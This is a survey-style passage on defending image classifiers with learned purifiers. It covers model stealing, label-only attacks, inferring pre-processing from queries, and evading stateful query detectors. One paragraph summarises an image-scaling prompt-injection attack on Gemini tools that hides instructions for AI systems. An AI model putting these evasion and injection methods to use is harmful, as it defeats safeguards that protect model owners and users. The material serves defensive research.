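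The face copy trained only on pictures of other people, each labelled with whichever of the 100 celebrities the classifier picked. It could then identify those 100 celebrities about three times out of four, compared with one time in a hundred by guessing. A few mislabelled pictures in the public collection may have helped. The title calls the method "privacy preserving" because the defender never receives the weights or the full training set. Yet the defender obtained a face recogniser for people whose pictures it had not collected, using only the classifier's top labels.

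These accuracy figures don't directly measure how often the copy and the classifier agree. Oksuz and colleagues warn that a copy can have high test accuracy and still agree poorly with the original.

### Purifying until a detector is satisfied

The labelled images also train a Bayesian network, which judges whether an image is still adversarial. Instead of one fixed set of weights, a Bayesian network has a probability distribution over weights. The defender draws $S$ sets of weights from it and classifies the image with each, which gives probability vectors $p_1, \dots, p_S$ with average $\bar p$. Two measures of uncertainty follow:

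$$U_{\text{data}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p_i) - p_i p_i^\top\right), \qquad U_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}(p_i - \bar p)(p_i - \bar p)^\top$$

$U_{\text{data}}$ is large when each draw spreads probability across several classes, and $U_{\text{model}}$ is large when the draws give different predictions. If half of the draws assign probability 1 to "cat" and the other half assign probability 1 to "dog", $U_{\text{data}}$ is zero and $U_{\text{model}}$ is high.

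To set the alarm thresholds, Theagarajan and Bhanu attacked the copy with very weak perturbations of 1/255 and measured both uncertainties on the attacked images. Each threshold is the mean minus three standard deviations. If an image exceeds either threshold, the system runs it through several existing purifiers, such as MagNet and PixelDefend, and averages their outputs. The average goes back to the Bayesian network, and the loop repeats up to three or four times, depending on the dataset. If the image still exceeds a threshold, the system rejects it.

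The detector was 79.3% accurate on CIFAR-10 at 13/255, and most of its errors were false alarms. False alarms do little harm, because one round of purification changed the label of at most 2.6% of harmless images in any of the six datasets.

The limit on rounds is based on the observation that later rounds hardly change the image. Theagarajan and Bhanu connect this with a theorem that purification has a lower bound, but the theorem establishes only that the average loss can't fall below the loss at the best image within the allowed distance. A purifier can stop changing an image long before the loss reaches that bound.

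The table shows accuracy in per cent under PGD at 26/255, more than three times the usual budget. The attacker computed the perturbations on a copy of the classifier with the same architecture and training data as the defender's, and ignored the purifiers.

| Images | No defence | Best single purifier in the loop | All purifiers in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 24.51 | 86.42 | 88.41 |
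| Vehicles | 12.76 | 75.07 | 75.78 |
| Celebrity faces | 17.94 | 62.58 | 62.97 |

The gain over no defence is large, but it is unclear from the results how much came from classifier feedback. The purifiers work with any classifier, but every one in the comparison ran inside the loop, so there is no figure for them without the copy and the detector. A better copy made little difference. Adding half of the real training images to the vehicle copy's data raised the copy's accuracy by 4.5 points and the defended system's by 2.4.

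The results tables also don't give the share of images the system rejected. For the traffic signs, the average $U_{\text{data}}$ after purification was only about half a standard deviation below the threshold, so many images may have stayed above it.

### A defence that has to stay hidden

Theagarajan and Bhanu assume the adversary sees only the final label, not the outputs of the purifiers or the Bayesian network. They admit this is "a strong assumption" and measure what happens without it. The next table gives the time two graphics processors took to produce 50 successful PGD attacks on the CIFAR-10 system at 26/255.

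| Parts of the defence the attacker knows | Time |
|---|---|
| None | 34 hours |
| One purifier (ShieldNets) | 14 hours |
| Two purifiers (MagNet and ShieldNets) | 5.4 hours |
| Bayesian network | 10 minutes |
| Bayesian network, with every image purified at least once | 31 hours |
| Everything | 6 minutes |

An attacker who knows the Bayesian network can craft images that it accepts as clean, and these skip the purifiers. Purifying every image at least once prevents this, but only while the purifiers stay secret. An attacker with full knowledge needs about seven seconds per image.

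An operator who runs everything on its own servers can keep the intermediate images private, so the assumption has some basis, but it protects less than it seems to. The purifiers are published designs that an attacker can retrain on public pictures. Users can see when an input is rejected, which reveals the detector's decision. The final labels are enough to train a copy of the full pipeline, even without the intermediate images. Theagarajan and Bhanu didn't test that attack. They ran six attacks that query a model up to 1,000 times per image, but they ran them against the undefended classifier and then passed the resulting images through the defence.

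### Stealing a model in order to defend it

Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker copy the full pipeline. Their defense begins with a step they describe as model stealing, in which a generator trained on unrelated pictures produces synthetic images that the classifier labels with high confidence. A ResNet-18 then learns to reproduce the classifier's predictions on these images. The defender needs none of the original training data, but the method uses the classifier's confidence as well as its top label.

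The next component is a wavelet noise remover. A wavelet transform splits an image into coarse coefficients, which hold the broad shapes, and detail coefficients, which hold edges and texture. Attacks mostly disturb the detail coefficients, especially the small ones. The remover keeps all the coarse coefficients and the largest $k$ per cent of the detail coefficients, sets the rest to zero and turns the result back into an image. To choose $k$, Nayak and colleagues filtered clean and attacked synthetic images at each setting of $k$ up to 50 and counted how often the classifier's label matched its label for the unfiltered clean image. For CIFAR-10, the count stopped rising when $k$ reached about 16.

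Filtering also removes useful detail, so a U-Net called the regenerator learns to restore it. Write $P$ for the noise remover and regenerator together, $\hat f$ for the copy's outputs, $\hat p$ for its probabilities, and $x^*$ for an image attacked through the copy. The regenerator minimises

$$-\cos\big(\hat f(P(x)), \hat f(x)\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat p(P(x^*)) \,\|\, \hat p(P(x))\big) + \|P(x) - x\|_1 + \|P(x^*) - x\|_1$$

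The cosine term makes the copy respond to a purified clean image as it does to the original. The $D_{\text{KL}}$ term makes the copy's outputs for the attacked and clean versions match, and the other two terms keep the pixels close to the original. The $D_{\text{KL}}$ term does not work on its own, because a regenerator that turns every image into the same image satisfies it perfectly. With only that term, accuracy on clean images was 9.8%, no better than guessing.

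The protected classifier was AlexNet, an early image network. For the figures below, the attacker used the same stealing method to train another AlexNet on the outputs of whichever system was in place, then computed perturbations of 8/255 on that copy. All figures are CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.58 | 2.19 | 8.55 |
| Noise remover | 77.92 | 14.04 | 21.34 |
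| With regenerator, pixel terms only | 78.85 | 15.97 | 23.77 |
| With regenerator, all terms | 73.77 | 31.72 | 40.56 |

The last two rows differ only in the terms that use the copy, so comparing them shows the effect of its feedback. The feedback raised accuracy under PGD by about 16 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 5. AutoAttack was less effective than PGD here, probably because it stops as soon as it fools the attacker's copy, which leaves little margin for the attack to transfer to the real system.

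Accuracy depends on whether the defender or the attacker has the better copy of the classifier. The defender used a ResNet-18, a stronger network than the attacker's AlexNet. When the attacker also used a ResNet-18, accuracy fell to 21.93% under PGD and 29.48% under AutoAttack. Nayak and colleagues don't report how closely the attackers' copies matched the defended pipeline. Part of the gain may come from the pipeline being harder to copy rather than from better removal of perturbations.

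Like the guided denoiser, the regenerator was trained on attacks that did not account for the purifier. This is a missed opportunity, because a copy of the classifier on the trainer's own machine could supply the millions of gradients needed for full-pipeline training without further queries to the original.

### The price of a copy

Nayak and colleagues don't give a query count. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) estimates more than 50,000 queries for an attack that appears to use the same stealing method. Choosing $k$ could take far more, because the published steps send the real classifier two filtered versions of every synthetic image at up to 50 settings. For 50,000 images, that is up to 5 million queries. The trainer could avoid most of them by using a small sample or by querying the copy instead.

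Oliynyk and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to copy a ResNet-34 CIFAR-10 classifier that had 93.61% accuracy, using only the classifier's top labels. The table shows the percentage of new images to which the two models gave the same label.

| Images sent to the classifier | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 82.50 | 91.01 | 93.40 |
| A similar public dataset | 71.49 | 84.69 | 89.64 |
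| Pictures from an image generator | 66.32 | 73.40 | 77.28 |

They reached 78.55% accuracy with 10,000 queries by choosing the generated pictures more carefully. Earlier attacks without real data had used millions of queries. Two that also received only labels reached 6 to 9 points higher accuracy, but used 8 million queries each.

Copying is easier still when the copy and the classifier start from the same public model. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) sent 5,000 ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10 classifiers and trained a large vision transformer on the top label returned for each. The copy and the classifier agreed on 94.28% of test images when the classifier was built on the same transformer, and on 73.20% when it was a ResNet-18 with only its last layer retrained. Agreement was lower on harder tasks. When the task was to distinguish 67 kinds of indoor scene, it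 was 60.52%, even with the same transformer.

At a tenth of a cent per query, 5,000 answers cost $5 and 45,000 cost $45, compared with $5.8 million for query-only purifier training. *Model Privacy* (2025) describes a 2016 attack that copied a simple model, a classifier of handwritten digits, with 100 queries for less than a dollar.

However, high agreement doesn't guarantee useful gradients. A copy of the ResNet-34 with the same architecture, trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, reproduced 98% of the original's correct answers but only 21% of its mistakes. Any accurate classifier would share most of the correct answers, so much of what the copy learned was the task rather than the particular network. When Oliynyk and colleagues attacked their copies with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer, at most 16% of the attacks also fooled the original.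 They suspect that the perturbations were too small to transfer.

A defender with labelled pictures might therefore do nearly as well with a local classifier trained without the protected classifier's outputs. In denoised smoothing, denoisers trained with public surrogate classifiers performed nearly as well as those trained with full access to the protected classifier on ImageNet, though not on CIFAR-10. Diffusion purifiers trained with one classifier also worked almost as well with others. Neither Theagarajan and Bhanu nor Nayak and colleagues compare their copy with an independently trained classifier, so it's unclear how much accuracy the copying added.

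### A second model to guard

If a defender can build a useful copy from the classifier's answers alone, so can an attacker with the same access, and attackers did it first. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the use of copies to craft transferable adversarial examples to work by Papernot and colleagues in 2017. In the undefended rows of the tables above, adversarial examples crafted on a copy with the same design as the defender's copy cut the traffic sign classifier's accuracy from 96.45% to 24.51%, and those crafted on the stolen AlexNet cut the original's accuracy from 82.58% to 2.19%.

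Training on a copy lets the classifier's owner close the trainer's account early, after perhaps 50,000 answers, whereas query-only training keeps it open for months. But the owner can't recall the copy. Whoever holds it, including anyone who steals it from the trainer, can compute attacks offline, without query limits or monitoring. The trainer has to protect the copy almost as carefully as the owner protects the original, and should delete it once the purifier is finished.

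Defences against model theft also hinder an honest trainer. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the scores sent to suspicious accounts. They find that copies trained on the noisy scores generally get worse by about the intended amount. A purifier trained on such a copy would presumably get worse too. Averaging $M$ answers to the same image divides the noise variance by $M$ but requires $M$ times as many queries. If the provider derives the noise from the image, repeated queries return the same answer and averaging does not help. Small changes to the labels alone offer little protection. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences that altered about 1% of the labels, and in most cases the copies lost no more than a percentage point.

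As with query-only training, providers can't easily tell an honest trainer from an attacker, so a trainer who wants undisturbed scores has to ask for them. The trainer also has a legal reason to ask, because current law protects machine learning models as trade secrets, according to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025).

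## What attackers gain when the purifier or its training is exposed

An attacker can learn about a defence by querying the deployed system, because every answer depends on the defence. The top labels from a few dozen to a few hundred queries are often enough to identify ordinary pre-processing such as cropping or JPEG compression, and an attacker who accounts for the pre-processing needs much smaller perturbations. Nobody appears to have identified a trained purifier this way, or to have measured whether a purifier trained with classifier feedback reveals more about the classifier than one trained without it. Most countermeasures make attacks harder but don't prevent them, and some hinder honest trainers more than attackers.

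### Identifying the pre-processing from labels

*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) began with the problem that existing attacks are much less effective when a classifier's inputs are pre-processed. An attacker who sees only top labels typically starts with an image that the classifier puts in a different class from the original picture. The attacker then submits many slight variations of that image and uses the labels to move it closer to the original. A standard attack of this kind needed an average perturbation of Euclidean length 3.7 against an ImageNet classifier alone, and 28.5 when one simple pre-processing step was added in front of it.

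The simplest method of resizing an image from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 224 × 224 keeps 50,176 of its 1,048,576 pixels, about 5%, and discards the rest. An attacker who doesn't know which pixels survive spreads the perturbation over the whole image, so most of it is wasted on pixels that are discarded. The full perturbation is then 1,024/224 ≈ 4.6 times as long as the part that reaches the classifier, which is close to the penalty that Sitawarin and colleagues measured.

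They identify the pre-processing by guessing and checking. The attacker takes two images with different labels and repeatedly narrows the difference between them. The result is a pair, $u_0$ and $u_1$, that differ by one brightness level at a single pixel and still get different labels. This takes about 40 queries. The pair is delicate, because almost any further change that reaches the classifier gives both images the same label. The attacker then guesses a pre-processing step $\tilde t$ and changes both images in a way that this step would erase:

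$$\tilde t(u_0') = \tilde t(u_0), \qquad \tilde t(u_1') = \tilde t(u_1)$$

To test a guess that the service crops off the borders, for example, the attacker repaints the borders. Both labels stay unchanged if the guess is correct, but at least one will probably change if it is wrong. The attacker repeats the check until the chance of a false match is below 1%.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on ImageNet classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, with ten models in each experiment. On average, they needed 52 queries to find the crop, 70 to find the JPEG quality, and 632 to find an arbitrary resizing step. Finding the resizing step took only 49 when they limited the candidates to common sizes and methods. The attacker needs to make these queries only once and can then attack any number of images. The attacks themselves used 5,000 queries per image.

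The table shows how much the knowledge helps an attacker. It gives the average length of the perturbation that HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, needed to make a ResNet-18 misclassify an image.

| Pre-processing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker takes it into account |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Reduce to 4 bits per value | 9.7 | 3.1 |
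| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Neural image compressor | 25.1 | 15.8 |
| SwinIR, a neural denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |

The last two rows used images of other sizes, so their values can be compared only within each row. With JPEG compression, the informed attacker needed a smaller perturbation than against the bare classifier.

In the tests that tracked progress, attackers who ignored the pre-processing never matched those who knew it, even with extra queries. The perturbation stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries.

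Sitawarin and colleagues studied learned purifiers only in the second half of their work, where they gave the attacker the network, either SwinIR or one of the compressors, and measured how much that helped. They tested identification only on resizing, cropping and JPEG compression. Their identification method would not transfer easily to learned purifiers, because it needs a list of candidates and nobody can list all the possible weights of a neural network. It also needs changes that the purifier erases exactly, whereas a network's output usually shifts a little with any change to its input. If the purifier adds random noise, the delicate pair's labels will flip even when the attacker changes nothing. A purifier with published weights is easier to identify, since the attacker can put those weights on the list. The attacker could then test for behaviour that distinguishes one published purifier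 from another, though this too is untested.

Knowing the purifier helps an attacker only if the attack uses that knowledge well. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes an earlier method that takes image resizing into account. When Sitawarin and colleagues adapted this method to the SwinIR denoiser, it needed a perturbation of 55.0, more than twice what an attack that ignored the denoiser needed.

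Identifying a product's pre-processing has since become a practical step in attacking it. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that display hidden instructions only after an AI system shrinks them. The security company first had to identify each system's shrinking algorithm and its software implementation. According to SecurityWeek, the attack worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant, among others.

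### What each kind of exposure gives away

**Training queries and their logs.** Anyone who reads a log of the classifier's answers can use it as a dataset for copying the classifier. Earlier copying experiments needed between a few thousand and 50,000 answers, and one pass of query-only purifier training produces 9.65 million. However, the queried images come in groups of 193 near-identical ones, so a copier would probably learn less from each answer than from the answer to a new photograph. The log is more useful for estimating gradients, because the trainer estimated them from the same answers. If the trainer received exact gradients, the log could be even more useful, since about 100 exact gradients were enough to reconstruct a small CIFAR-10 network in 2018. Nobody appears to have copied a classifier from the log of an actual purifier's training.

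The log also exposes the purifier because the logged images are the purifier's outputs. A company that runs the classifier for a customer can therefore see what the customer's purifier does at every stage of training.

An attacker who obtains a purifier's stored training attacks can use them against the classifier wherever it runs without the purifier. The guided denoiser's training set held 210,000 attacked images. Such a set also shows which kinds of attack the purifier was not trained on, such as the smooth perturbations that later defeated the guided denoiser. If the set includes one-step attacks, subtracting the clean image from the attacked one reveals the sign of the classifier's gradient at every pixel value. For Inception v3, that is up to 268,203 signs per image. The 2018 reconstruction used full gradients, and there seems to be no measurement of how well signs alone would work.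 A trainer who attacks the full pipeline generates new attacks for each batch and doesn't need to store them.

**Purifier checkpoints.** Trainers save copies of the purifier's weights as they go. An early copy resembles the finished purifier, so an attacker could use it as a surrogate. Two consecutive copies could reveal more. With plain gradient descent and step size $\eta$, the difference between them for a single training image is

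$$\phi_{t+1} - \phi_t = -\eta \left(\frac{\partial P_\phi}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\top} \nabla_z L$$

An attacker who has the training image can compute everything here except the classifier's gradient $\nabla_z L$. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient has 3,072 unknown values, and a denoiser with half a million weights gives half a million equations, so in principle the attacker can solve for it. But trainers update on many images at once, use optimisers that blend successive updates, and save the weights only occasionally, so the equations would contain thousands of gradients mixed together. It is unknown whether an attacker could still recover anything useful.

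Researchers have measured the effects of releasing a purifier's weights better than those of any other exposure. An attacker who also has the classifier's weights can run an ordinary white-box attack, which reduced the guided denoiser's accuracy to zero. In the SwinIR test, the attacker had the purifier but could only query the classifier, and knowing the purifier cut the required perturbation by more than half. However, SwinIR was built to restore photographs, so this test does not involve training with classifier feedback.

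An attacker with the weights can also look for inputs that the purifier makes worse. In one test, Zhou and colleagues found that purification increased the average distance between attacked images and the clean ones from 7.51 to 18.68, so the purifier added more distortion than the attacker had.

A service might show users the purified image that its classifier received. For CIFAR-10, each purified image gives an attacker 3,072 numbers, compared with one label, and the attacker can train a substitute purifier on pairs of submitted and purified images. Theagarajan and Bhanu assumed that the purified images stay private. They timed attackers who had the purifiers themselves, so their results don't show how much the images alone would help.

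Hiding processed images can also keep users from noticing an attack. SecurityWeek notes that in some cases, particularly with a command-line tool, victims of the image-scaling attack do not see the shrunken image in which the malicious instructions become visible.

### Does feedback make the purifier reveal more?

No published experiment appears to compare what purifiers trained with and without classifier feedback reveal about the classifier, or to test an attacker who starts with only a purifier. What follows is therefore inference.

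The linear model from earlier sections shows that a purifier can contain a great deal of information about its classifier. The training attack there moves each of the 3,072 inputs in the direction $s_i$, the sign of that input's weight. A purifier that deletes this pattern computes

$$P(x) = x - \frac{s^\top x}{3{,}072}\, s$$

Anyone who has the purifier can run one image through it and subtract the output from the input. The difference is a multiple of $s$, so it reveals the sign of every weight in the classifier, although all the signs may be reversed. The attacker can check for this with one or two queries to the classifier alone, and can then carry out the full gradient sign attack. The attack fails against the pipeline because the purifier removes exactly this pattern, but it endangers anyone who uses the classifier without the purifier.

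In this example, the information comes from the training attacks, not the loss. A purifier trained on the same attacked images with an ordinary pixel loss would learn to delete the same pattern. An experiment would therefore need at least three purifiers with the same architecture: one trained on random noise, one trained on attacks against the classifier with a pixel loss, and one trained on the same attacks with the classifier's loss. The experimenter could give an attacker each purifier in turn, with the same number of queries each time, and compare how well the attacker copies or fools the classifier.

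A deep network's gradient changes from image to image, so its purifier has no single pattern to reveal. But the logit-trained guided denoiser added perturbations that pushed images towards the right answer. An attacker might reverse that push by computing

$$x' = x - c\,(P(x) - x)$$

with some strength $c$, which requires no access to the classifier at all. Whether this would fool the classifier is an open question.

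Two earlier results suggest that the leak may be modest. A guided denoiser trained with Inception v3 protected a ResNet almost as well as one trained with the ResNet itself, so much of what it had learned applied to both networks. That would make it less useful for copying a particular classifier, though no less useful for fooling it. Liu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning diffusion purifiers on perturbations chosen to maximise the purifier's own pixel error did not improve robustness. Such perturbations probably differ from the ones that fool the pipeline, which suggests that the purifier alone would be of little help in attacking it.

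### Should secrecy matter at all?

White-box accuracy measures how well a defence holds up against an attacker with full access to the defence. A leak can therefore only move the defence from its oblivious score towards its white-box score, so an operator who plans for the white-box score does not need to worry about leaks.

How far robust accuracy can fall after a leak depends on how the purifier was trained. The guided denoiser loses all of its robustness at 4/255, a drop of about 75 percentage points. The autoencoder that Li and colleagues trained against full-pipeline attacks loses 19 points on CIFAR-10, from 62.8% to 43.6%. A leak thus seems to do less damage with the kind of training that needs the most access to the classifier. Within the certified radius of a smoothed classifier, a leak does no damage unless the certificate is wrong, which has a small statistical chance of happening.

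This reasoning is right about claims of robustness, provided that the white-box attack was a good one. An operator who relied on DiffPure's first white-box score, about 71% on CIFAR-10, would have badly overestimated its robustness. The reasoning is less helpful for deciding how carefully to guard a purifier, because real attackers seldom have full access to a system, and many working systems benefit from that. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that pre-processing defences largely fail under white-box attack, yet small amounts of random noise hindered all the label-only attacks of the time. Pre-processing can help even when nobody intended it as a defence. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that transferred perturbations became less effective once the target's usual resizing and cropping were restored.

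The same holds for newer systems. *MissClick* (2026) describes attacks on models that decide where to click on a computer screen. JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the attacks' success rate from 75% to below 21% on one model and from 73% to below 17% on another. The attacker did not know about either step, and the paper warns that the results don't show how well these steps work against one who does. An operator with such a defence could lose much of its protection if details leak, whatever its white-box score.

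Partial knowledge can also reduce the effort an attack takes. Attacking Theagarajan and Bhanu's system took hours without knowledge of the defence and minutes with full knowledge. But an attacker who knew only how Naseer and colleagues had trained their purifier gained almost nothing. A white-box score cannot show these differences because it measures the attacker's final success, not the effort.

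Finally, robust accuracy measures only one kind of harm. If purifier training reveals enough to copy the classifier, the classifier's owner loses a trade secret, even if the pipeline withstands every attack. Customers who use the same classifier without the purifier also become easier to attack. For an owner deciding whether to give a trainer feedback, copying may be a larger risk than attacks on the pipeline.

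### Coarser answers and query limits

A provider can return only the top label, round the scores, or add noise to them. These measures used to make attacks need far more queries. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) ran a label-only version of NES, an attack that estimates gradients from random directions. It needed 325,200 queries on average to make the classifier assign a CIFAR-10 image to a chosen wrong class. With scores, NES needs about 900 queries, according to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023). Both attacks could change each value by up to 5% of its range.

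Attacks designed to use only labels have since removed most of that difference. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which moves along the boundary between two classes and took 14,720 queries in tests by Chen and colleagues. In 2023, Feng and colleagues needed about 1,300 queries with a later label-only method, even though a detector was rejecting similar queries. That attack limits the overall length of the perturbation, so the comparison is approximate.

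Attackers can also use labels alone to identify pre-processing and train a useful copy of the classifier. The query-only purifier training described earlier needs scores, so a provider that switches to returning only labels prevents honest users from training a purifier that way but only partly hinders attackers.

Query limits have the same drawback. *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Square Attack cut an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 26.6% within 200 queries per image and to 0.9% within 2,500. The attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that lower the score of the correct class. A limit low enough to stop it would also stop purifier training, which uses 193 queries per image in every pass and makes hundreds of passes. Identifying a crop takes about 50 queries in total, so no reasonable limit would prevent it.

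Query limits work better where some queries are riskier for the attacker than others. Debenedetti and colleagues (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, note that systems for filtering malware or harmful content may slow down or suspend an account that submits too much of it. Existing label-only attacks submit many such inputs, so they risk this penalty, which an attacker on an ordinary photo classifier does not face.

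### Detecting related queries

Attackers who estimate gradients have to submit many similar images, which a provider can look for. The detector by Chen and colleagues uses a small neural network to turn each query into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar lists. It raises an alarm when a new query's list is too close, on average, to the lists of the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger an alarm.

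Both attacks that Chen and colleagues tested eventually succeeded every time, but NES set off 6,377 alarms per image and the Boundary Attack set off 288. Both attacks set off one alarm for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a detector that compares each query with 50 others and clears its memory after each alarm. If the provider closes the account after each alarm, an attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts for one image. When Chen and colleagues disguised the queries by rotating, shifting or brightening the images, the attacks still set off at least a hundred alarms on average.

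Later attackers evaded the detector. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised it for missing most of an attack's queries, a weakness that helps an attacker with many accounts. Faster attacks need fewer accounts. Feng and colleagues used two accounts on average to complete the Square Attack and 21 for the slowest of their six attacks.

Blacklight's detector compares short fingerprints of images across all accounts and rejects any query that resembles an earlier one. All six standard attacks failed against it on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues then used the rejections for information. Their attacker varies the distance between queries until the detector accepts most of them, keeps later queries that far apart, and replaces any the detector still rejects. Success rose from 0% to between 81% and 99%, depending on the attack. For NES, this took about 1,500 queries instead of 900, which adds less than a dollar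 at commercial prices. The largest extra cost they found was about $18 per image.

Making the detector stricter by raising its threshold increased false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Feng and colleagues considered answering suspicious queries with random labels instead of rejecting them, so that the attacker learns less. But then an attacker may get a wrong label just by submitting the same clean image twice.

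*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight caught nearly all runs of competing attacks but missed a randomised version of the paper's own attack. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, evaded Blacklight by changing one random pixel in each stretch of the image that it might fingerprint. They also found that it mistook harmless series of similar pictures, such as stills from a fixed camera, for attacks. In their ImageNet test, its false-positive rate was 42%. Tuning removed the false alarms but reduced detection from 91% to 54%.

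Their own detector first collects similar queries, then tests whether the classifier's probability for a given class drifts across them. In a series of harmless stills, this probability should vary without a pattern, but during an attack it drifts because each query builds on earlier answers. The detector caught essentially all the attacks, usually within 20 to 45 queries, with a false-positive rate of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues report that it also resists the method by Feng and colleagues. That makes it the most promising of these detectors, although a 6% false-positive rate would be high for a busy service.

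Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no detector of this kind can catch an attack computed elsewhere. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes using these detectors against model theft, where some thieves also submit slightly altered versions of earlier queries. A thief who sends several thousand different photographs would not leave this pattern, and could train a copy of the model, compute attacks on it and submit only the finished images.

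An honest trainer would set off constant alarms. At one alarm per 51 queries, a single pass of query-only purifier training would produce about 189,000 alarms. The provider would have to exempt the trainer's account, and an attacker who took over that account could then send queries without triggering any. Detection also requires the provider to keep and protect a history of queries. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues store only the 256 numbers per image.

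### Randomised purifiers

Guo and colleagues showed that a purifier can make query attacks easier. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) after 200 and 2,500 queries per image, with perturbations of up to 8/255. DISCO is a neural purifier that always produces the same output for a given image.

| Defence | Clean | Square, 200 | Square, 2,500 | NES, 200 | NES, 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 26.6 | 0.9 | 83.4 | 11.9 |
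| Blurring | 76.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 50.7 | 7.6 |
| DISCO | 86.3 | 21.0 | 2.1 | 83.0 | 34.7 |
| Random noise | 77.1 | 64.1 | 60.5 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| PuriDefense | 84.1 | 77.3 | 67.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 85.5 | 77.5 | 67.3 | 83.8 | 78.8 |

After 200 queries of the Square Attack, the classifier was less accurate with DISCO than without it. PuriDefense uses similar purifiers but picks one at random from a pool for each patch of the image. Two queries therefore pass through different combinations of purifiers, so the difference between their scores no longer reflects only the attacker's change. This takes about as much computation as a single purifier. With PuriDefense, accuracy after 2,500 queries was much higher than with DISCO and about the same as with adversarial training.

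The randomness slows an attacker down but does not hide the gradient. In the analysis by Guo and colleagues, the attacker's estimate is correct on average for the mean of all the purifiers, so an attacker who takes enough measurements will find a perturbation that works against most combinations. Suppose that the random choice shifts a score by 0.05, while the attacker's test step changes it by 0.005. The difference between two answers then has a random error of about 0.07. To bring this down to 0.005, the attacker must average

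$$\left(\frac{0.07}{0.005}\right)^2 \approx 200$$

answers at each point. That is expensive, but a test step ten times as large needs only about two, provided the score still changes roughly in proportion to the step. A provider could make repeated answers identical by deriving the random choice from the image itself. The attacker could then change one pixel by one brightness level and get a new draw.

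The comparison used five standard attacks, none designed to average out this randomness, so the accuracy figures are probably too high for a determined attacker. The purifiers were also trained with a pixel loss on attacks against undefended models, as in older defences that failed under white-box attack. An attacker who obtained the pool could average gradients over it. Randomised purifiers therefore protect reasonably well against outsiders with limited queries and make identification by guess and check much harder, but they do not make it safe to release the weights.

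### Keeping training in-house

An owner who trains the purifier inside the company does not need an outside trainer or that trainer's queries. The owner can use exact gradients without sharing them, generate attacks as needed, and delete checkpoints after training. No experiment seems to have measured how much leakage this prevents, but keeping logs and gradients inside the company avoids exposing them to an outside trainer.

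In-house training cannot prevent the exposures that deployment creates. Customers can still copy the pipeline from its answers. If the owner ships the purifier to customers' devices but keeps the classifier on a server, attackers have the purifier but not the classifier, as in the SwinIR test. In-house training also doesn't help a customer of a remote service who wants a purifier that the provider does not offer. That customer can train one using public classifiers or images alone, without feedback from the provider.
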